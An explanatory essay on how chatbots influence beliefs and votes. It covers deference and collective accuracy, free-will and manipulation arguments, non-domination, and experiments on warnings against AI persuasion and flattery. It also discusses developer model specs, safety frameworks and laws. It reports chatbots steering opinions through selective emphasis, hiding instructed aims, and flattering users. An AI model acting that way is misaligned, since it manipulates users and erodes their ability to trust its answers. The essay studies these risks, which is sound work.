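A society can make worse collective decisions when everyone defers to the same chatbot, even if each person has good reason to defer. Suppose 1,001 residents vote on whether a bridge is safe. If each has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, because individual errors mostly cancel. If they all follow a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each resident becomes much more accurate, but the majority will be right only 90% of the time.

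This result can occur even if only some residents defer to the chatbot. When the chatbot is wrong, all its followers vote the wrong way, and the independent voters can usually outvote them only if the followers make up less than about a sixth of the town. The example exaggerates how much a society could lose, because people who read the same newspapers were never fully independent. Deference can also help. If each resident had only a 40% chance of being right on their own, perhaps because the bridge looks sounder than it is, the majority would almost always be wrong without the chatbot.

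Independent judgement also helps people find mistakes. Marchal and colleagues worry that people could stop critically reviewing the knowledge AI systems produce. Suppose the residents of a town ask a chatbot whether a bridge is safe. A resident who inspects the bridge herself and publishes what she finds may correct the chatbot's answer for everyone, but she does all the work while her neighbours share the benefit. Each resident can therefore have good reason to trust the chatbot, even though the town would be safer if a few of them checked its answer.

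## Does being shaped by a chatbot threaten free will?

Someone who trusts a chatbot too readily may still choose freely what to do with its answers. Philosophers often understand free will as the control over our actions that we need to deserve praise or blame for them. One old worry about free will comes from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. If determinism is true, everything we do follows from events before we were born. Compatibilists think people could still act freely in such a world, which incompatibilists deny. Chatbots add nothing to this dispute, because a voter who asks ChatGPT would be no more a product of earlier causes than one who reads only newspapers.

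A chatbot's influence may affect whether a particular choice is a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires and values that move someone are authentically hers. A woman could be free to vote as she likes and still vote according to values that someone else had instilled in her.

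### When is a view someone's own?

Suppose Anna has no settled view on nuclear power. For six months she asks a chatbot about her energy bills, a nuclear power station planned nearby and the storage of its waste. The answers are accurate but give more space to the risks than to the benefits. When her town holds a referendum, she votes against the station and can explain why. Philosophers developed the relevant accounts of free will without chatbots in mind, so the verdicts on Anna apply their ideas rather than report their claims.

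Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that this craving didn't move him. For Frankfurt, someone's will is free when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to be moved by. An unwilling addict fails this test, but Anna passes it, since concern for safety decided her vote and she is glad to be someone who votes on such concerns. The chatbot's part in this would make no difference to Frankfurt, because he held that how freely a person acts doesn't depend on where the conditions behind the choice came from, as De Marco and Cyr point out in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024).

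Frankfurt's condition seems too generous if the influence goes deep enough. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the founder of a community has conditioned its members since childhood to want only what they can have. They meet Frankfurt's condition because they are wholeheartedly content with their desires, but the philosopher Robert Kane objects that their purposes belong to the people who conditioned them. If the chatbot had gradually changed Anna's idea of what a good citizen cares about, she would likewise endorse the concerns it had given her. Requiring her to endorse that idea of citizenship too wouldn't solve the problem, because the chatbot could have shaped that endorsement as well. Frankfurt himself, in a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, wrote that a person may feel unfree on realising that the match between his will and his wishes is "only a happy chance".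 He therefore seems to give some weight to origins.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person's way of deciding must respond to reasons, meaning that it would have led her to act differently in at least some situations where she had good enough reason to. It must also be her own, meaning that she has accepted it through reflection on herself as someone who makes decisions. Anna's decision responded to reasons if she would have voted for the station had inspectors published strong evidence that it was safe. A person who has heard only one side can still respond to reasons in this sense, because the condition concerns how she handles reasons rather than which ones she encounters. But if Anna simply voted however the chatbot advised, her vote would respond to reasons only as well as the chatbot's answers did. Whether this way of deciding was her own would depend on whether she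 had thought about deferring to the chatbot and accepted doing so.

John Christman and Alfred Mele think a person's history matters as well. Christman (2020) explains in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* that on accounts like his, endorsing a value doesn't count as autonomous if the person did so under conditions that effectively prevented reflection. Anna could have stopped to reflect at any point. We could also show her the chatbot's answers beside more balanced ones and see whether she still accepts the view as hers or feels estranged from it. Two users who had read the same slanted answers might react differently, so one could be autonomous when the other isn't.

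Mele compares two killers. Chuck freely worked at becoming wholeheartedly cruel. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erased her values overnight and implanted Chuck's. The next day she killed a neighbour, acting on values she now fully accepted. Many people judge Chuck responsible for his killing but not Sally for hers, although their minds were alike when they acted. Anna is in a far better position than Sally, because nobody erased the values she could have used to resist. On a historical account, her vote is therefore probably her own, unless months of use had weakened her ability to reflect.

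### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom, an incompatibilist, argues that a person can meet all the usual compatibilist conditions and still not be responsible. His four cases differ only in the source of Professor Plum's selfish reasoning. In each case, Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, would have refrained in some other situations, and sometimes restrains his selfishness for moral reasons.

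| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Just before he deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes him selfish enough to ensure the killing |
| 2 | Neuroscientists created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time |
| 3 | His family and community trained him to be this way when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true |

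Pereboom expects us to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Case 2 adds a delay between what the scientists do and what Plum does, which hardly seems to make him responsible. Case 3 replaces the scientists with parents and neighbours, who are less strange but have the same effect. Case 4 removes the special training and leaves only ordinary causes. In all four cases, factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does. If none of these changes makes him responsible, he isn't responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

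In an earlier version of Case 1, the scientists controlled Plum from moment to moment, and critics replied that he was hardly an agent. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom therefore compares the button to everyday influences, such as a bad smell that makes people judge others more harshly. He imagines that the scientists calculate the least selfishness that will ensure the killing and induce that amount, 15 units. If Plum had just received a big pay rise, the killing would have required 16 units, so he would have spared White. Plum therefore still responds to his circumstances, although the scientists know what he will do. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) still finds a relevant difference in Case 1, so the dispute continues.

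Michael McKenna advises other compatibilists not to rely on such differences, because an incompatibilist can usually adjust the example to remove them. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, he instead starts with Case 4, in which Plum grew up normally and can feel guilt, gratitude and resentment like anyone else. The two sides disagree about whether Plum is responsible, so an open-minded person should start out undecided. If no case differs from its neighbour in a way that matters, she should also be undecided about Cases 3, 2 and 1.

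McKenna argues only that it's unclear whether Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1. The outcome depends on whether someone is more sure that the button removes Plum's responsibility or that people are responsible in ordinary life. Pereboom accepts that his argument can't compel a compatibilist who has different intuitions.

In Mele's zygote case, a goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the entire state of her deterministic universe to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Many people judge that Ernie isn't responsible for what he does, even though no one interferes with his mind as it develops. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer replies that the intentions of whoever created Ernie are irrelevant to his responsibility as an adult. He thinks that even if an ordinary couple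 had conceived Ernie with the same aim, this wouldn't affect whether he was responsible 30 years later.

De Marco and Cyr describe a case with no manipulator, in which an electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman, Natalie, much as the psychologists changed Sally. If Natalie isn't responsible for the killing that follows, the reason can't be that someone manipulated her. The case suggests that a slant nobody intended would affect Anna's freedom as much as one a developer had ordered, provided the answers were the same. The developer's intention would still matter to whether anyone had manipulated her.

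### Where does a chatbot belong in the series?

Anna's situation is least like Case 1. The scientists alter Plum's brain, whereas the chatbot makes claims that she can question. The scientists also ensure the killing, while the chatbot only makes one vote more likely. But the uncertainty about her vote may matter less than it seems. De Marco and Cyr discuss a woman called Paru, whom manipulators change as they changed Sally. It is a matter of chance whether Paru kills one neighbour, kills his twin or faints, yet she still doesn't seem responsible for the killing. The better reason to think Anna's vote is her own is that she kept her values and her ability to assess what she read.

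She therefore belongs somewhere between Case 3 and Case 4. As in Case 3, one source has pushed her in one direction, but she is an adult and can consult other sources. A child who learned about the world mainly from one chatbot would be closer to Case 3. An adult in one of the delusional spirals described earlier might be too, if he had stopped listening to everyone else.

Upbringing usually shapes people more deeply than a chatbot does, and children can't refuse it. Schooling is compulsory too, though pupils have several teachers and may learn to question what they hear. Adults generally know that an advert is selling something, but adverts often work by association instead of giving reasons. If a few slanted answers were enough to make Anna's vote unfree, growing up in a fiercely partisan family would be more than enough, yet few people excuse adults from such families for how they vote.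 Pereboom would accept that none of these people has the kind of free will that basic praise and blame require, but his reason applies to everybody, so it isn't a special objection to chatbots.

Chatbots differ from parents and teachers in ways this comparison leaves out. A teacher who loses an argument with a pupil may change her mind and teach the subject differently. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots adapt to what users write but don't reflect on and revise their own norms, as real partners in an argument must. Parents and teachers also influence people in many different directions, whereas a slant in a widely used chatbot pushes most of its users the same way.

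### Free choices, steered total

Suppose 10,000 people use Anna's chatbot, and 5,100 of them oppose the power station, when only 5,000 would have without the chatbot's slant. That difference of 1 percentage point matches the uncertain estimate from Kalla's field experiment. If the slant moved nobody the other way, a randomly chosen opponent has about a 2% chance (100/5,100) of being someone it moved.

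No experiment can show who the hundred are. Anna doesn't know whether she is one of them, and all 5,100 opponents can give reasons for their view.

Each of the hundred may still have chosen freely on all the accounts above. Many were probably close to undecided, so an extra paragraph about nuclear waste was enough to sway them. If the paragraph was accurate and relevant, they responded to a reason. Their reasoning may have been no worse than that of people who had made up their minds years earlier.

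Elections without chatbots can work the same way. An official who puts extra polling stations in districts that favour her party may raise turnout there by a percentage point. The additional voters all choose to go, and none could prove that they would otherwise have stayed at home. The official has still steered the result, and we would object that she used her position unfairly, not that she took away anyone's free will.

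Whether a person's choice is free depends on how she makes it. To control how many people make a given choice, a developer needs to know how people respond on average. The scientists in Pereboom's thought experiment have to make one particular man commit a murder, but a developer can be wrong about many individuals and still predict the overall result, just as an insurer can predict the number of car accidents without knowing who will have them.

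*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar worry about nudging, which means steering people by changing how their options are presented without forbidding any. Supporters of nudging hope it leaves people free. The paper argues that nudging through large AI systems could invisibly shape how a whole society thinks and suppress the scattered trial and error by which people find the truth. This is a prediction rather than a finding. If it came true, the loss could be serious even if every user still made her own choices.

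### Power that nobody uses

Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner's republican conception of liberty offers another way to explain what may be wrong. On this view, people are free when nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has arbitrary and unaccountable power over them. *Digital Domination* (2025) explains that someone can then be unfree without experiencing any interference, and that interference isn't always unjust. The paper argues that AI already dominates its users in this sense.

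In *Grok, Is This True?* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Kreuder compares people who depend on chatbots to a student who can afford medical school only because a rich and vengeful uncle pays the fees. The uncle may never withdraw the money, but she has to live knowing that he could if she displeased him. A few edits to Grok's instructions greatly changed its answers, so its users' picture of the world depends on its owners' preferences, even when the owners aren't misleading anyone. Kreuder contrasts chatbots with books, because a chatbot's owners can change its output at any moment.

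Kreuder also argues that relying on chatbots weakens people's ability to do their own research, which makes them more dependent. This claim is less secure because the evidence for lasting loss of skill is still limited. The episodes with Grok much better support his claim about the owners' power, at least over the chatbot's answers.

Critics can object that non-domination is too strict a standard for freedom, because anyone's neighbour could attack them and a water company could poison a city. A republican can reply that courts and inspectors keep such power in check, whereas a developer that quietly changes how its chatbot discusses nuclear energy faces few comparable controls. This reply makes freedom a matter of degree, because checks are never perfect. It also means that a developer can't make its users free merely by promising to behave well.

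Users can also stop using a chatbot, whereas the student can't leave her uncle's influence without giving up medicine. Anna could switch to another chatbot or read a newspaper. That protects her only if she notices the slant, which is hard when it's slight, and if the alternatives don't share it. Even so, most people rely on a chatbot for political information far less than the student relies on her uncle, so they seem less dominated than she is.

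A deeper disagreement is about whether unused power matters in itself. Someone who understands freedom as the absence of interference can say that the uncle's power matters because he might use it, so a smaller chance of interference means a smaller loss of freedom. On that view, a developer that was almost certain never to slant its chatbot would pose almost no threat. Republicans answer that the student still has to keep her uncle happy. That is less convincing for Anna, who doesn't have to please the developer and may never think about it.

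Non-domination therefore seems to apply better to the town than to Anna. A developer that can change the probability of her voting a certain way by one percentage point has little power over her life. If it can also choose which side wins a close referendum, and residents can't find out or object, it has considerable power over what the town decides. The complaint is then that the residents don't fully govern themselves together, even though each of them votes freely. The strength of that complaint depends on how much influence the developer has, which we can't learn from a definition of freedom.

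Benjamin Lang and Matthieu Queloz have debated the same problem for personalised AI advisers, which would help people reason about their own values. Queloz objects that such advisers could manipulate users where power is unequal. An adviser might tell a user that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, which she would find hard to dispute. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that it would be just as hard to resist if it came from 30 close friends and relatives.

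Lang adds that once a properly designed adviser was paired with a user, it would take in information only from her. Outsiders could influence her through it only by way of its built-in basic assumptions, for example about logic and evidence. Today's chatbots don't meet this condition, because their developers keep control of them. Lang concedes that it would be hard to verify that an adviser wasn't secretly promoting someone else's values. He agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should come before helping people to realise their aspirations, and that the public should be able to contest the norms such advisers follow.

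## What reduces the influence, and what does not?

Users can rarely see how a developer has set up a chatbot, but they could learn to be more wary of its answers. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether a warning or a short lesson helps, and the results depended heavily on what the researchers told people.

### Lessons for users

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. All participants then had at least three exchanges with a chatbot trying to change their opinion. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed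 one of 15 political questions.

The warning reduced opinion change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. That figure is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. The average reduction in points was 2.1 on a 100-point scale, only about a quarter of the 8.4-point change in the control groups. Some of that 8.4-point change may not have been persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against the participant's view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. If so, these figures understate the share of real persuasion that the warning removed.

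Participants' general trust in generative AI did not fall detectably (0.8 points out of 100). But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning made people less willing to believe accurate information. Their chatbots always had instructions to persuade, on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. Researchers could test this by showing people the warning before a chatbot corrects a false belief. If the warning also halved the effect of accurate corrections, it would make people harder to persuade without making them better informed.

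A longer lesson raises the same problem. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 US participants played a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the answers that would score best. The others watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked participants to donate to charity, asked them for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

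Compared with the video, the role-play lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%. If half the video group had been persuaded, about 37% of the role-play group would have been. The study was small, so the true reduction in the odds could be from 4% to 65%. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the request for charity. Among people who paid, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. They may have become more discerning, but this comparison leaves out everyone who refused to pay, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

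### Why other warnings fail

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of notice in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and another saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a flattering chatbot while a warning banner stayed on the screen throughout.

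| What the notice told people | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| This is AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Policy | Opinions moved 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no notice |
| This is AI, and here are its aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Policy | Opinions moved 6.3 points |
| Chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may be one-sided (Orchinik and Rand) | Policy | Opinion change fell by 48% in the main analysis |
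| This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Personal conflict | Trust fell slightly, with no clear change in how right people felt |

The plain AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised this even without a label. The fuller notice gave them new information about what the chatbot was trying to do, and they argued back more. People may not need to know which side the chatbot will take, since Orchinik and Rand found no detectable difference between their general warning and one that also revealed the side.

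This doesn't explain why the warning about flattery failed, because that warning also described the chatbot's behaviour. Perhaps flattery is harder to resist because people have to admit that they may have been wrong, whereas they can resist a political argument by keeping their existing view. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their notice worked differently for people who already supported the policy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which their warnings didn't change, or that people think such warnings apply to others. They also can't rule out a small benefit, a reduction of up to 0.2 SD in people's sense of being right.

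Timing may matter as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose a book and could later swap it for a cash bonus. After a debriefing, the share who kept the book fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. The ratings imply that, even before learning of the chatbot's hidden incentive, people who used the interface intended to rely on the advice about one scale point less than the control group did. Learning of the incentive then lowered intended reliance by 0.6 points in the control group. But early warnings do not always work, since warnings about a biased writing tool failed whether people received them before or after writing.

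Even the notices that worked would be of limited use against a latent slant. A campaign knows what instructions it gave a chatbot and can disclose them, but a developer can't disclose a slant it hasn't noticed. Users may also stop reading a warning they see every day, which studies of single conversations can't measure.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, counts misleading emphasis as deception even when every statement is true. This matters because chatbots told to be accurate could still promote conspiracy theories by choosing suggestive facts. Anthropic allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and relevant appeals to emotion. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing a user, or the user would resent finding out, Anthropic treats that as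 a warning sign of manipulation.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer its opinions. Anthropic also notes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards one view could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It accepts that people can reasonably rely on a chatbot, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided they would trust it less if it became unreliable.

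OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity is a default that users and outside developers can override only with explicit instructions. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than revenue. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred steering users by selective emphasis or omission.

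Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rules out one-sided chatbots. OpenAI's promise about system messages doesn't cover products that other companies build on its models. Anthropic's constitution lets companies that build on its models turn off balanced perspectives, for example to help people practise debating, but doesn't let them deceive users in ways that could harm them. A campaign's chatbot might therefore be acceptable if it openly argued for a candidate, but would not be if it posed as neutral.

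In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic avoids the question of what happens when loyalty to the company conflicts with building trust in information. For example, a user who asks whether Anthropic's products are safe needs an answer that doesn't favour Anthropic.

### Do the models follow the rules?

An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models against their developers' published principles, using language models to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's principles but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Because the two companies' principles differ, these scores don't show which model behaves better.

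In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules, though OpenAI considers that part small. The tests use a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many rules as possible, so the newer models' failure rates of 11% and 13% don't show how often they break the rules in ordinary conversations.

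Tests that judge answers one at a time can also miss a slight slant that shows only across many answers. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how they make models follow their model specs and how well the models do so. Such reports would be more useful here if they gave separate figures for political balance and sycophancy, since a good average can hide a poor score on either.

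### Respecting a view and correcting it

Developers want chatbots to let people reach their own conclusions, but also to tell them when they are wrong. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* asks models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, but to give critical feedback when appropriate. Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to reason for themselves, but also to avoid empty validation and deliberately vague answers.

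Suppose a father opposes a vaccine requirement at his daughter's school because he thinks the vaccine causes infertility. A chatbot can tell him that the evidence contradicts this and leave him to make the value judgement about whether the requirement is justified. He may still oppose it because he thinks parents should decide.

Deciding which errors to correct is harder. If a chatbot always corrects opponents of a vaccine requirement who exaggerate the vaccine's risks, but doesn't correct supporters who exaggerate the disease's risks, it will push users towards supporting the requirement, even though each correction is accurate. Auditors could check for this by giving a chatbot equally serious errors from both sides and comparing how often it corrects each side.

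On personal questions, people often take a neutral reply as quiet approval. To avoid endorsing what someone did, a chatbot may therefore have to mention the other person's side, which some users will see as criticism.

### Several voices instead of one

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the single assistant with several personas that answer side by side. The mock-up has a sceptic, an optimist, a fact-checker and a philosopher. Someone who asks about rent control would see competing answers and have to compare them, instead of accepting one that looks finished. The paper is a review and does not test the design.

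The closest tests give mixed support for using several chatbot personas to reduce influence. In a study of 94 university students, those who used a chatbot that replied with probing questions scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking than those who used an ordinary chatbot, but the questioning chatbot had only one persona. In a study by Song and colleagues, several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar personas could increase the pressure to conform.

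The personas would also usually run on the same model. If the model can produce few good arguments against rent control, its sceptical persona will argue badly, and users may conclude that the case against rent control is weak. On settled questions, a panel of personas that disagree could create unwarranted doubt. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to one persona, several that agree or several that disagree, and measure how accurate their beliefs are as well as how far their opinions move.

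Ghosh and colleagues describe another design in which users commit to a position before the AI shows them counterarguments. This would at least make people think first, though it could make them more attached to their initial answer.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would instead deal with the risk through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

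Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

This kind of threshold suits a model that could help someone run a devastating fraud or propaganda campaign. It works less well for a slight slant in everyday answers, which requires no unusual ability. Google DeepMind's experiments also suggested that a covert goal can matter more than manipulative tactics, so a developer would need to control the goals people give its model as well as measure the model's skill at manipulation. OpenAI's approach can in principle cover everyday answers, but it depends on how well the models follow the Model Spec.

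### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. The rule helps against bots that pose as people. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an experiment in the week before it took effect and found that an AI notice does almost nothing to reduce persuasion when people already know they are talking to a chatbot.

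Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require campaigns to disclose who sponsored an advert and how it was targeted. A campaign using a chatbot would similarly have to disclose the chatbot's aim and instructions. Because a campaign could write a misleading notice, they want regulators to be able to audit it. Disclosure would also put honest campaigns at a disadvantage, because participants who saw the fuller notice found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties. A public health agency that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same reaction.

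Laws on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, mainly address emotional harm. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both require reminders that the chatbot is not human and procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Results from Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that reminders that the chatbot is not human will not, on their own, make adults less susceptible to flattery, but the researchers did not test the procedures for people in crisis or any effect on children. They think the product itself needs to change, as it would under a New York bill they cite, S9051B, which would prohibit features considered unsafe for minors.

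The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, comes closer to addressing influence on a whole population. Developers of the most powerful models who sign it agree to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including the strategic distortion of beliefs across large groups. The word "strategic" fits a campaign or a hidden instruction much better than an unintended slant. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026.

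### What outside researchers can see

To measure influence in real use, researchers need to know what answers people received, which model version wrote them and what instructions it had. They also need to survey the same people over months and compare them with similar people whose chatbot answered differently. Developers hold most records of the answers and instructions, and could create the comparison by staggering an update, as described earlier. Without that comparison, researchers with complete chat logs would know what people read but not whether it changed them.

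This access currently depends mostly on the developer. Anthropic's researchers could analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations, and OpenAI has shared data with university researchers it works with. Outsiders can pay to send questions to a model directly, but the consumer product may answer differently, as it did in the Convovo study of the midterm races.

Researchers can get closer to real use by recruiting users. The Princeton team asked questions through volunteers' own ChatGPT accounts, and the WildChat conversations came from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Volunteers could also donate copies of their past chats or install a browser extension that records new ones. These methods don't need the developer's permission, but people who share their conversations may differ from those who don't, especially when the conversations are about their health or marriage.

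The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines so they can study risks to society, such as effects on elections. This rule covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it, or a service it is part of, as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, the right applies to data the company already has and doesn't oblige a developer to run an experiment.
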